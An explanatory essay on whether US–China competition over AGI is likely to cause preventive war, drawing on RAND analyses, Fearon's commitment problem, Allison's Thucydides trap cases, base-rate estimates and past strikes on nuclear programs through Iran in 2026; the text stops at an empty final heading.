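# The case that competition over AGI is unlikely to cause preventive war

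## What preventive war is, and what the claim says

A preventive war is one that a state starts because its leaders would rather fight now than face a stronger rival later. Political scientists have long studied such wars, mostly in cases involving rising great powers or countries trying to build nuclear weapons. In the last few years, the idea has also appeared in arguments about artificial intelligence. Companies in the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, and some analysts expect the country that gets there first to gain an economic and military lead that no other country could close. A government that believed this and saw itself losing would have a reason to use force while it still could. Other analysts, several of them at RAND, an American research organization known for its defense work,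 accept that this reason exists but still think war is improbable.

### Preventive war, preemptive war and preventive attack

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a familiar case of preventive war. The Bush administration argued that Saddam Hussein was seeking weapons of mass destruction and that the United States would be in more danger if it waited until he had them. The argument did not depend on an Iraqi attack being imminent. After the invasion, American inspectors found no active nuclear program, so the nuclear danger was largely a matter of what people in Washington believed. Beliefs will matter with AGI too, because nobody has yet seen what it can do.

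A state starts a preemptive war when its leaders believe the other side is about to attack. In May 1967, for example, Egypt moved troops into the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. On June 5 Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Historians still argue over whether Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, meant to attack, but the case for striking was that war was coming anyway and it was better to shoot first. Leaders considering a preventive war are instead worried about a war that is years away and may never happen.

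People often confuse preemptive and preventive war. The Bush administration, for example, called its preventive policy preemption. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, OscarD (2025) warns of a significant risk of "pre-emptive war" before one state develops artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields. The reasoning is about a coming change in relative strength, so the usual term is "preventive war".

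"Preventive attack" is a broader term than "preventive war". It covers any use of force or sabotage to halt a rival's growing power, whether or not a war follows. In June 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not go to war with Israel over it. In an AGI race, hacking a rival's AI system to corrupt its training would count as a preventive attack, and so would sabotaging the power supply to a rival's data center. Someone can consistently expect many such attacks and still think war unlikely.

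### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee the outcome should prefer a deal that reflects it over fighting. Political scientist James Fearon examined why rational states still fight in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War". In OscarD's summary, Fearon found two main reasons. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and gains by exaggerating them. The second, which OscarD thinks matters more for AI, is the commitment problem. A rising state can offer its declining rival generous terms today, but it cannot credibly promise to keep to them once it is stronger, because no higher authority would enforce the promise.

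An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Two states divide a disputed territory today and will divide it again in ten years. Either can fight instead, and whoever wins a war today keeps the whole territory for both decades. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning now and a 10% chance in ten years. The territory is worth 1 per decade, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If the declining state fights today, it can expect 0.7 for each decade, less 0.1, or 1.3 in total. Suppose the rising state offers it the entire territory for the first decade to avoid war. In the second decade, the rising state could expect 0.9 less 0.1 from fighting, so it would accept no less than 0.8, leaving at most 0.2 for its rival. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining state, so it attacks. The two states lose a total of 0.2 by fighting, which a binding promise would have saved.

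If the declining state instead expects to still have even odds in ten years, the rising state would then settle for 0.4 and the declining state could get as much as 1.6 by keeping the peace, so there is room for a deal. A commitment problem therefore leads to war only when the shift in power is large and fast compared with the cost of fighting, because a slow or modest shift leaves time and room to bargain.

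### What AGI means in this debate

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND (2025), is the paper that most directly asks whether the AGI race will lead to preventive war. It defines AGI as advanced AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned, each define AGI slightly differently. The editors report that most of these definitions describe a system that does valuable or important tasks at or beyond human level, is general in scope, and has some degree of autonomy.

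Such definitions do not include military power. A machine that could do most office work as well as a person would qualify as AGI. Whether owning it first would let one country dominate another is a separate question. Burdette and Demelash assume rapid progress toward AGI and ask what would follow politically.

Writers who see a high risk of war are often writing about superintelligence, a stronger technology than the AGI covered by the RAND findings. The two categories overlap, however. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, starts by describing superintelligence as AI that can perform thousands of functions as well as humans or, in some cases, dramatically better. Much of that would count as AGI under Burdette and Demelash's definition. Some disagreements about the risk of war may therefore come from different assumptions about the technology.

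### The claim, and those who doubt it

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios for how the pressure to act early could turn into a preventive war, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also conclude that war seems more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

"Low in absolute terms" is a modest claim. A 1% chance of war between the United States and China would be low but still very serious, given what such a war could do. The claim is also about war. In the abstract of a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash again call the probability of war low, but frame the comparison about monopolies in terms of preventive attacks. Neither wording commits them to thinking that sabotage, hacking or a limited strike is improbable,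 and evidence that states are hacking each other's AI laboratories would not by itself refute their claim.

A shorter and broader statement of the sceptical case came from Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, all of RAND, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025. Their title was "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". Preventive war is one of the six ways. The others, as RAND summarizes the article, are these:

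- AI gives a state such an advantage that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- AI lowers the human and material cost of fighting, so that aggression looks cheaper.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders look abroad for a distraction.
- AI systems take military actions that nobody intended, and these start a crisis or make one worse.
- AI tools that advise leaders give them wrong or very hawkish advice.

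The four conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. They point to restraints that have worked before. Leaders usually manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements reduce the danger further.

This argument from continuity is only as strong as its assumption that AGI would leave those restraints in place. Fearon thinks AGI would leave nuclear deterrence in place, and his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that nuclear-armed states will remain vulnerable to each other. The word "directly" also leaves room for indirect effects. For example, an economic crisis caused by AI might make a government more reckless and therefore more inclined to preventive war. Even if preventive war is improbable, that does not settle how likely AI is to contribute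 to war by all six routes together.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and a contributor to the same collection, rates the danger higher. He argues that fierce competition already pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as the technology advances. He also warns that a state which believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent could feel an "imperative to strike first". Fearon would reply that no rival will get that close. But Brundage's warning is about what a state believes, and Mueller, who co-wrote the *Bulletin* article, supports him on this point. In his own chapter, Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, so even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could move a government to act.

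Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race for superintelligence makes war between great powers more likely if superintelligence would confer a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no other state could resist the leader's will. People who want their country to race usually expect such an advantage, and Katzke and Futerman argue that if they are right, the rival government can see it too. The argument has the merit of starting from a premise that advocates of racing usually accept, but it gives no reason to think the premise is true.

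Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang belong in this group with a qualification. They expect states to disable rival AI projects that threaten them, mainly through sabotage. Their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), would use that expectation to deter states, they hope, from making a bid for dominance. They consider preventive attack much more likely than the RAND authors do, but how far the two groups differ on the likelihood of war is harder to measure, since it depends on how often sabotage would escalate. Mazarr wants a stable path to superintelligence just as much, but would rather build it on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience than on threats.

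The sceptics don't regard the race as safe either. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) hold that an all-out race poses serious national security risks for the United States if it is driven by the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. A year earlier, Mueller had endorsed the view that competition over AGI "probably won't" cause preventive war. These positions are consistent because a war can be unlikely and still be worth a lot of effort to make less likely.

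### Four variables

Burdette and Demelash analyze the pressure for a preventive attack in terms of four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. This list follows the paper as Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes it in his newsletter (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*).

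The expected power shift can vary in size, speed and duration. According to the paper, the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable advantage for whoever develops and adopts it first. If they expect the advantage to be temporary, they have much less reason to attack, because a country that falls behind for two years and then catches up has suffered a tolerable setback. Clark makes the same point about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy and its armed forces. If AI diffuses slowly, governments will feel they have time.

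Effectiveness is whether force would achieve its aim. Bombing one data center achieves little if the rival has ten more and has copied the software elsewhere. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, at least if reaching AGI requires ever more computing power. Clark presents this as a way to make an attack more costly. It does that to some extent, but its larger effect is to reduce what an attack would achieve.

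Costs include the attacker's own losses, retaliation, broken trade and, in the extreme case, nuclear war. Burdette and Demelash count more than armed conflict under the fourth variable, the sense that conflict is inevitable. Leaders may also expect that a rival, once stronger, will make excessive demands and back them with threats. A government can fear this without expecting ever to be invaded. But if its leaders think they could live tolerably next to a stronger rival, as Canada lives next to the United States, even a very large power shift gives them little reason to fight.

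Clark concludes that the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will transform everything. That covers only the first of the four variables. A wholly convinced leader might still find that the rival has too many data centers to destroy, or that it has nuclear missiles. Burdette and Demelash set more conditions. In their account, leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they think that the shift will be decisive and irrevocable, that it will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force can prevent this without a general war that would destroy them anyway.

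### A test for the decision to attack

The four variables fit into a simple inequality. Let w0 be the chance of national ruin that leaders expect if they wait, where ruin means conquest, subjugation or destruction. Let w1 be the chance of ruin that remains after an attack, leaving aside any nuclear war that the attack itself sets off. Let q be the chance that the attack does set one off, and let c stand for all its other costs on the same scale, so that a loss a twentieth as bad as ruin counts as 0.05. "Attack" here means an open use of force, large enough to risk war. It is attractive only if

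w0 − w1 > q + c

and only if no cheaper measure does as well. The left side is what the attack buys. It is large when the power shift is large, when conflict or coercion seems certain to follow, and when force would really stop the rival. The right side is the price.

Consider a government that puts its chance of ruin at 10% if it waits and 6% if it attacks, with a 5% chance of nuclear war and other costs of 4%. It would be paying 9 points to gain 4, and it should wait. A much more frightened government might see the choice like this (the numbers are again invented):

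| Option | Chance of ruin | Added chance of nuclear war | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Attack | 20% | 5% | 4% | 29% |
| Export controls and espionage | 25% | 0% | 2% | 27% |

The inequality holds easily for this government, since 30 is more than 9. It should still not attack, because export controls and espionage would leave it slightly better off than war would. A rational government goes to war only if its fear is great and its alternatives are poor.

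The arithmetic is approximate. If nuclear war has already ruined the country, the remaining chance w1 no longer matters, so the nuclear risk adds exactly q × (1 − w1), not q. This makes a difference of one percentage point in the table. A more important simplification is counting every kind of ruin as equally bad. Leaders who would much rather live under a rival's domination than die in a nuclear war should give domination less weight, which lowers w0 and makes attack less attractive. Some leaders may consider domination worse, particularly if they would lose their power or their lives after the rival's victory.

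The test also uses leaders' beliefs about all four quantities, so a government can pass it because its leaders are mistaken. A government that passes would attack, but the attack would become a war only if the other side fought back.

The case of AGI can then be judged one term at a time. The record of rising powers gives a first estimate of how often leaders have found the left side larger than the right, before accounting for what is special about AI. Past strikes on weapons programs are evidence about q and c, because the targets governments chose indicate how low both had to be before they acted. The size of w0 depends mostly on whether a lead in AI would be big and lasting enough to put other countries at the mercy of the country that holds it. Timing also matters, because leaders who can still attack next year have reason to wait unless some visible event convinces them that next year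 will be too late. Nobody knows w0 or w1 precisely, so much also depends on how governments behave when they are unsure.

Nuclear weapons largely determine q. They also affect w0, because a country whose nuclear forces would survive anything an AI-armed rival could do has much less to fear from coming second. Trade and investment between the rivals are part of c. Whether a measure short of attack would do as well depends on the options states have, from export controls to copying the leader's technology. War could still happen if leaders badly misjudge one of these terms, or if a state that already has AGI and means to stay the only one faces an opponent too weak to make q and c large.

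## How often rising powers have been attacked

Estimates of the chance of a preventive war over AGI usually start from the record of rivalries in which one great power was catching up with another. The best-known count is the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled by a project under the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. It covers sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one. Twelve of them, or 75%, ended in war. Allison calls the danger the Thucydides trap, after the Athenian historian who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made war inevitable.

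That rate counts every war between the two sides, whoever started it. If it applied to the United States and China, the sceptics would be badly wrong. But a preventive war is started by the state that is losing ground, so the more useful figure is how often that state attacked.

### Allison's sixteen cases

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Allison's team built the list by going through standard histories, such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and noting every rivalry between a major rising power and a major ruling one. When historians disagreed about a case, the team followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year, and they aimed to include every case since 1500. They were studying rapid shifts in the balance of power as a cause of war, but they concede that scholars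 have no agreed measure of national power, so whether a shift took place depends on the judgment of historians.

The last column below follows the accounts in the case file.

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Result | Who attacked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1400s | Portugal | Spain | No war | |
| Early 1500s | France | Habsburgs | War | Ruling: France, through allies |
| 1500s–1600s | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | War | Rising: Ottomans, 1526 |
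| Early 1600s | Habsburgs | Sweden | War | Rising: Sweden, 1630 |
| Mid to late 1600s | Dutch Republic | England | War | Rising: England, 1652 |
| Late 1600s to mid-1700s | France | Britain | War | Ruling: France, 1688 |
| Late 1700s to early 1800s | Britain | France | War | Rising: France, 1792 |
| Mid-1800s | France, Britain | Russia | War | Ruling: both, 1854 |
| Mid-1800s | France | Germany | War | Ruling: France, 1870 |
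| Around 1900 | China, Russia | Japan | War | Rising: Japan, 1894 and 1904 |
| Early 1900s | Britain | United States | No war | |
| Early 1900s | Britain | Germany | War | Rising: Germany, 1914 |
| Mid-1900s | Soviet Union, France, Britain | Germany | War | Rising: Germany, 1939 |
| Mid-1900s | United States | Japan | War | Rising: Japan, 1941 |
| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war | |
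| 1990s on | Britain, France | Germany | No war | |

The published list matches Allison's count of twelve wars, though it counts the Second World War twice. It shows that the rising power attacked first in eight cases and the ruling power in four.

Three of those four wars can be counted as preventive. The exception is 1688, when Louis XIV sent French troops across the Rhine to seize territory on his borders, not to stop a stronger Britain from emerging. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Francis I of France fought the Habsburgs to stop their rise. In 1870 French leaders thought they could still beat Prussia and had to do so before it grew stronger. In 1854 Britain and France wanted to keep Russia from taking over the weakening Ottoman Empire, so that war fits less well. Germany in 1914 also counts, because it was gaining on Britain but losing ground to Russia. That makes four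 preventive wars in sixteen cases, or 25%.

The count would rise to six in sixteen, or 38%, if it included two states that were rising by one measure but feared that their position was about to get worse. In 1627, Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden told his nobles that they had to resist the advancing Catholic forces before it was too late. In 1941, when an oil embargo threatened to cripple Japan, it attacked the United States.

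### Problems with the list

In *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, Hanania (2021) objects that Allison's criteria are too vague to determine which cases to include. A "rapid shift", for example, might take two years or several decades. Hanania asks why Allison counts Germany's growing influence in Europe after 1990, when Germany, Britain and France were already allies, but not the United States replacing France in Indochina. Students and faculty at New York University's Graduate School of Arts and Science had the same difficulty when they repeated the exercise with Allison's question, method and literature. They found 21 cases, but excluded three that they attributed to dynastic or religious rivalry, leaving 18.

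The result depends on which cases are counted. Allison's website names fourteen more candidates, and Hanania counts seven wars among them. Adding all fourteen would change the total from 12 wars in 16 cases to 19 in 30, or 63%. If war and peace were equally likely, there would be about a 4% chance of at least 12 wars in 16 cases and about a 10% chance of at least 19 in 30. Only the result from the original list is therefore statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

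Hanania also objects that Allison picked pairs of states that were already antagonists. He compares this to finding the most aggressive people in a bar and using them to estimate how often any two strangers fight. Japan's economy grew enormously after 1945, but Japan isn't on the list because it did not challenge the United States militarily. This is a good objection to the idea that growth alone leads to war, but it matters less for AGI because the United States and China are already rivals, so a list of rivals is the right comparison.

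Allison agrees that sixteen cases are too few to support claims about historical laws. Hanania criticizes him for also writing, in *The Atlantic*, that war between the United States and China is more likely than not, judging by the record.

The power shifts may not have caused the wars. *Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino, 2009) finds that transitions between leading powers are rare, have mostly been peaceful, and more often result from wars than cause them. It also finds that when rising and dominant powers do fight, neither side fights mainly to defend or change the international order. Several of Allison's cases support this. Sweden entered a religious war that had been going on for twelve years, and Britain went to war with revolutionary France after the French had overrun the Low Countries and executed their king. In cases like these, a shift in power may have raised the stakes,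 but the war had other causes too.

Thucydides himself might not have accepted the theory that carries his name. Misenheimer (2019), in *Thucydides’ Other “Traps”*, a case study for the US National War College, concludes that the Greek text does not support the claim that war was inevitable, and that war usually begins when leaders consider the alternatives and reject them. The historian Arthur Waldron, as summarized in a China-US Focus article that disputes his argument, points out that the Spartan king Archidamus told Athens it could avoid war if it only lifted the Megarian Decree, its trade ban on the city of Megara. What Thucydides meant doesn't affect the count of modern wars, but his history is weak support for the idea that a power shift leaves leaders no choice.

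### Does the preventive motive lead to war?

*Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) discusses a book by the political scientist Steve Chan that criticizes Allison at length. One of the reviewers, Jack Levy of Rutgers University, distinguishes attacks by the rising state from preventive wars by the declining state. In Allison's list the rising side attacked first twice as often as the declining side, although in theory preventive war should be more common, because a rising state does better by waiting.

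Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, tested statistically whether the preventive motive makes war more likely. He defined the motive in measurable terms and found that it was often present when states went to war, but had "no consistent statistical impact on the probability of war".

This fits the inequality in the previous section, since a state can have the motive and still decide that war would do it too much harm. The test may also have been unable to detect the effect. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* opens with the problem that the theory is about the changes leaders expect, while most data record only the changes that took place. If a government attacks a rival because it expects the rival to double its strength, the attack may prevent that growth, so it would never appear in the data.

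Other studies examine which declining states attack. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) finds that declining authoritarian governments preferred preventive war and that no democracy had ever started one against a rising challenger. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a later exception if preventive wars against weak states count. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) covers twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argues that the declining state's military strategy decides the outcome. War is likely if that state plans to win by rapid maneuver, but the shift passes peacefully if it expects to wear the enemy down slowly.

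### Britain and the United States

The American economy overtook the British one in the 1870s. By 1914 the United States used three times as much energy as Britain and made three times as much iron and steel. Its navy was still much smaller than the Royal Navy, but its tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910. If declining powers usually attacked rising ones, Britain ought to have been tempted to attack the United States.

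The two countries had come close to war before. In 1861, during the American Civil War, a Union warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys, and Britain sent troops to Canada. In 1895 the United States intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, causing a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. A few weeks later the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned his chancellor that war with America in the near future was more than a possibility.

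Britain chose to give way to the United States. By the end of 1903 it had made concessions over territory in Canada and Latin America, fishing rights and the future Panama Canal, and had received almost nothing in return. The Admiralty quietly stopped counting the United States under the Two-Power Standard, the rule that the Royal Navy should match the next two largest navies combined. In 1901 its civilian head said that the Americans could easily afford a navy larger than Britain's, and that he would never quarrel with them if he could avoid it. Three years later the First Sea Lord, the navy's professional chief, called it a waste of time even to prepare for war with the United States, because Britain was certain to lose.

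Salisbury understood the preventive argument. He regretted that Britain had not intervened in the Civil War, when it could still have cut American power to a manageable size, and remarked that "two such chances are not given to a nation". By the time British leaders took the shift in power seriously, the opportunity had passed. This may be common. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* that established powers often fail to stop a challenger because they have trouble identifying it early, particularly if it is careful not to provoke them.

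Britain's ability to tolerate American dominance also mattered. The United States was not going to invade Britain, whereas Germany, which was much closer, might. Levy reports that power transition theorists usually hold that Britain and the United States both supported the existing international order, which had made the United States rich and given British investors a profitable market. The two countries' shared political heritage also helped. In the terms of the inequality, British leaders expected little risk of ruin if they waited and heavy losses if they fought.

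Americans and Chinese trust each other much less than Americans and Britons did in 1900, so Britain's decision not to attack the rising United States is only partly reassuring. But it does show that a great power can see another overtake it, consider preventive war and decide against it.

### The Soviet Union in the 1980s

The Soviet Union was a declining power with nuclear weapons, which makes it a closer parallel. Allison lists it as the rising power of the Cold War, and for a time many Americans saw it that way. In the 1960s Paul Samuelson's best-selling economics textbook projected that Soviet output would overtake American output by the mid-1980s.

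By the mid-1980s the Soviet economy was stagnating, and the country was falling behind in computing, the technology its government expected to decide future wars. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff until 1984, warned that Western electronics were transforming conventional weapons and that his country was not keeping up. Soviet leaders also feared an attack. From 1981 the KGB ran an operation called RYaN to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear strike.

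The Soviet Union did not attack the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, signed an arms control treaty with the United States, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, and accepted a united Germany inside NATO. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a war between the superpowers. The Belfer Center reports that most historians credit the fear of nuclear destruction for the peace of the Cold War, while others point to distance, reconnaissance that reduced misunderstandings, or limits on the competition that both sides recognized.

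Decline was also easier for the Soviet Union to accept because its thousands of nuclear warheads protected it from invasion. Gorbachev believed that reform could revive the economy, so he did not see decline as permanent. A different leader might have taken greater risks. But the Soviet decline is not a separate entry among the sixteen cases, so the list leaves out a strong example of a declining power that kept the peace.

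### Germany and Russia in 1914

The most troubling precedent is Germany. Levy thinks Allison's file focuses on the wrong pair of countries by presenting the First World War mainly as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany. Their naval race was basically over by 1912, and German leaders feared Russia most.

Russia lost a war to Japan in 1905 and went through a revolution, but it had recovered by about 1910. In 1913 it announced a "grand program" to expand its army, and observers expected Russian troops to outnumber German ones three to one by 1917. Germany planned to defeat France in six weeks, while Russia was still mobilizing, but Russia was using French money to build railways that would cut its mobilization to two weeks. Levy stresses that German leaders feared having to fight Russia and France together once this plan no longer worked, rather than fighting Russia alone.

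Many German leaders argued for war while they could still win. Foreign secretary Gottlieb von Jagow later recalled that army chief Helmuth von Moltke told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years and that Germany should fight a preventive war first. After the Austrian archduke was assassinated in June, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary whatever it did, partly because it feared losing its only reliable ally. Historians still argue over whether the German government wanted a European war or was gambling that the other powers would back down. In either case, the belief that Germany had a better chance of winning in 1914 than in 1917 made the government more willing to risk war.

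Every term of the inequality favored war. German leaders thought that a later war was likely and that they would lose it, they had a plan that promised a quick victory, and no nuclear weapons existed to deter them. The plan also relied on rapid maneuver, as Lee's theory would predict. It failed within weeks, and about two million German soldiers died in the war that followed.

### Working the numbers

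Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from a small number of cases. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with a war and one without, so that two or three real cases cannot produce an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%.

| Cases counted | Wars | Raw share | Rule of succession |
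|---|---|---|---|
| All of Allison's cases | 12 of 16 | 75% | 72% |
| Allison's cases plus his fourteen candidates | 19 of 30 | 63% | 63% |
| Preventive wars by the declining side | 4 of 16 | 25% | 28% |
| Allison's cases after 1945 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 25% |
| Hanania's count since about 1950 | 1 of 7 | 14% | 22% |

The two cases after 1945 are too few to establish much. With no cases, the rule gives a 50% chance of attack. Two peaceful cases lower the estimate to (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%, but on the same assumptions the true rate could still be as high as 63% without being very surprising. If Germany in the 1990s doesn't count because it was already an ally of Britain and France, one case remains and the estimate rises to 33%.

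These post-war estimates cover war of any kind. On Allison's list, a third of the wars were preventive wars by the declining side. If that share still holds, the 25% estimate implies about an 8% chance of such a war over a whole rivalry. This figure is rough because it combines a rate from two recent cases with a share from twelve older ones, but it is a more sensible starting point than 75%.

### Would an AI-driven shift be different?

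Most of the power shifts on Allison's list took decades. If AGI arrives quickly and is as powerful as some expect, it could change the balance of power in a few years. Both sides of the argument can cite this difference.

People who think the risk is serious worry about speed, because a fast shift in power may rule out the kind of bargaining that Britain and the United States managed. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) presents a formal model in which less probable but more extreme power shifts are the most dangerous. AGI fits that description, since many people doubt that it will transform military power, and those who think it will expect a large effect. The finding on extreme shifts is purely theoretical, because the study's historical evidence concerns a different result, about interest rates on government debt. People worried about preventive war can also cite 1914, when German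 planners thought they had about three years before the balance of power shifted against them, and the result was a world war. A government today would notice its rival's rise sooner than Britain did, because AI companies announce their progress publicly.

Sceptics can reply that a short shift leaves less time for things to go wrong. If the 8% risk builds up evenly over a rivalry as long as the Cold War, which lasted about forty years, it comes to about 0.2% a year, or 1% over a five-year race to AGI. This calculation assumes that the danger grows with time, through repeated crises and accidents. If the danger depends instead on the size of the shift, a race that packs forty years of change into five has the full 8% risk, and possibly more. The commitment problem is about the size of the shift, so 8% is the safer starting estimate for preventive war.

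The threat in the German example was also easier to measure than a rival's lead in AI. Moltke could count Russian divisions and the days a Russian mobilization would take, and he could name the year in which his plan would fail. Nobody can yet say how much military strength each month of lead in AI would provide. Hanania adds that the world of the past five centuries differed from today's in wealth, communications and intelligence gathering as well as in weapons, so an average over that period may be a poor guide to the next case. This is a reason to distrust both the 75% and the 8%, since the 8% relies on a one-third share taken from the same wars.

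Lee's theory suggests that a declining state was most likely to attack when it thought it could win quickly. That pattern could become relevant again in an AI race if a state thought it could cripple its rival's program in a single blow, with bombs or a cyberattack, before the rival could respond. States have planned such strikes against nuclear weapons programs and have sometimes carried them out.

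## Why strikes on weapons programs have hit only weak states

The closest precedent for attacking a rival's AGI project is attacking its nuclear program, because in both cases the attacker wants to stop a technology before it is ready. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons.

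Most of these attacks were part of wars that had begun for other reasons. In 1942 British commandos tried to destroy a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, which the Allies thought the German bomb project depended on. During their war in the 1980s, Iran bombed Iraq's research reactor and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr. Outside such wars, states have struck nuclear sites in only three countries: Iraq, Syria and Iran. All three were much weaker than their attackers, and none had nuclear weapons. A sceptic can argue that nobody attacks a strong state's weapons program, so the United States and China have little to fear from each other. Whether that follows depends on why strong states' programs were not attacked.

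### Iraq and Syria

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq for peaceful research. The reactor was under safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Iranian jets had attacked it the previous September but did only minor damage. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in retaliation, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, during the Gulf War, but they landed far from it.

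People still disagree about whether the raid worked. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program afterwards, and several senior American officials later credited Israel with keeping the bomb out of Saddam Hussein's hands in 1991. According to a Belfer Center analysis, however, the attack set off a far more focused and determined Iraqi effort, which had brought the country to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by the Gulf War. Both views may be partly right. The raid ended Iraq's work at Osirak, but the program that followed was harder to find. American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991 because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

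Syria is a clearer success. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar, which Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the bombing would be easy, but wrote in his memoir that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback". Israel went ahead alone and faced very little blowback. Syria did not retaliate, few foreign leaders condemned the raid, and the Syrians bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

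### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their nuclear work in one place, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US, Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets*, Iran has more than thirty nuclear facilities, several of them deep underground. Israel began bombing them on June 13, 2025, and also attacked nuclear scientists. Israel had no bombs that could reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, which is inside a mountain, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program*. On June 22 the United States struck Fordow and two other sites, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a smaller salvo at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed two days after the American strikes.

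President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's program. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at less than six months, but the White House said the assessment was wrong. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes the damage as extensive and in many cases catastrophic, but adds that the attackers did not strike two key sites, one of them a mountain complex near Natanz. Before June, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that they later raised the estimate to nine months to a year. By these estimates, twelve days of bombing by two of the world's most capable air forces set Iran back by about half a year.

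Eight months later the same two countries attacked again. The war that began on February 28, 2026 had wider aims, including regime change, and its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran attacked Israel and American allies around the Persian Gulf, and it choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about 20% of the world's oil. A ceasefire in April led to an agreement in June, which collapsed in July. By November the Pentagon estimated that it had spent $48.3 billion on the war, which was still going on at the end of that month.

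The second round of strikes delayed Iran even less. In May, according to Ynet, American intelligence agencies still thought Iran was up to a year from a bomb, partly because the new campaign had concentrated on conventional military targets. By contrast, the Algemeiner's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (2026) describes an analysis of satellite images that found the strikes had greatly lengthened the time Iran would need and made technical failure much more likely. Both assessments can be right if Iran could still finish within a year but would now be much less likely to succeed.

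### What is left of Iran's program

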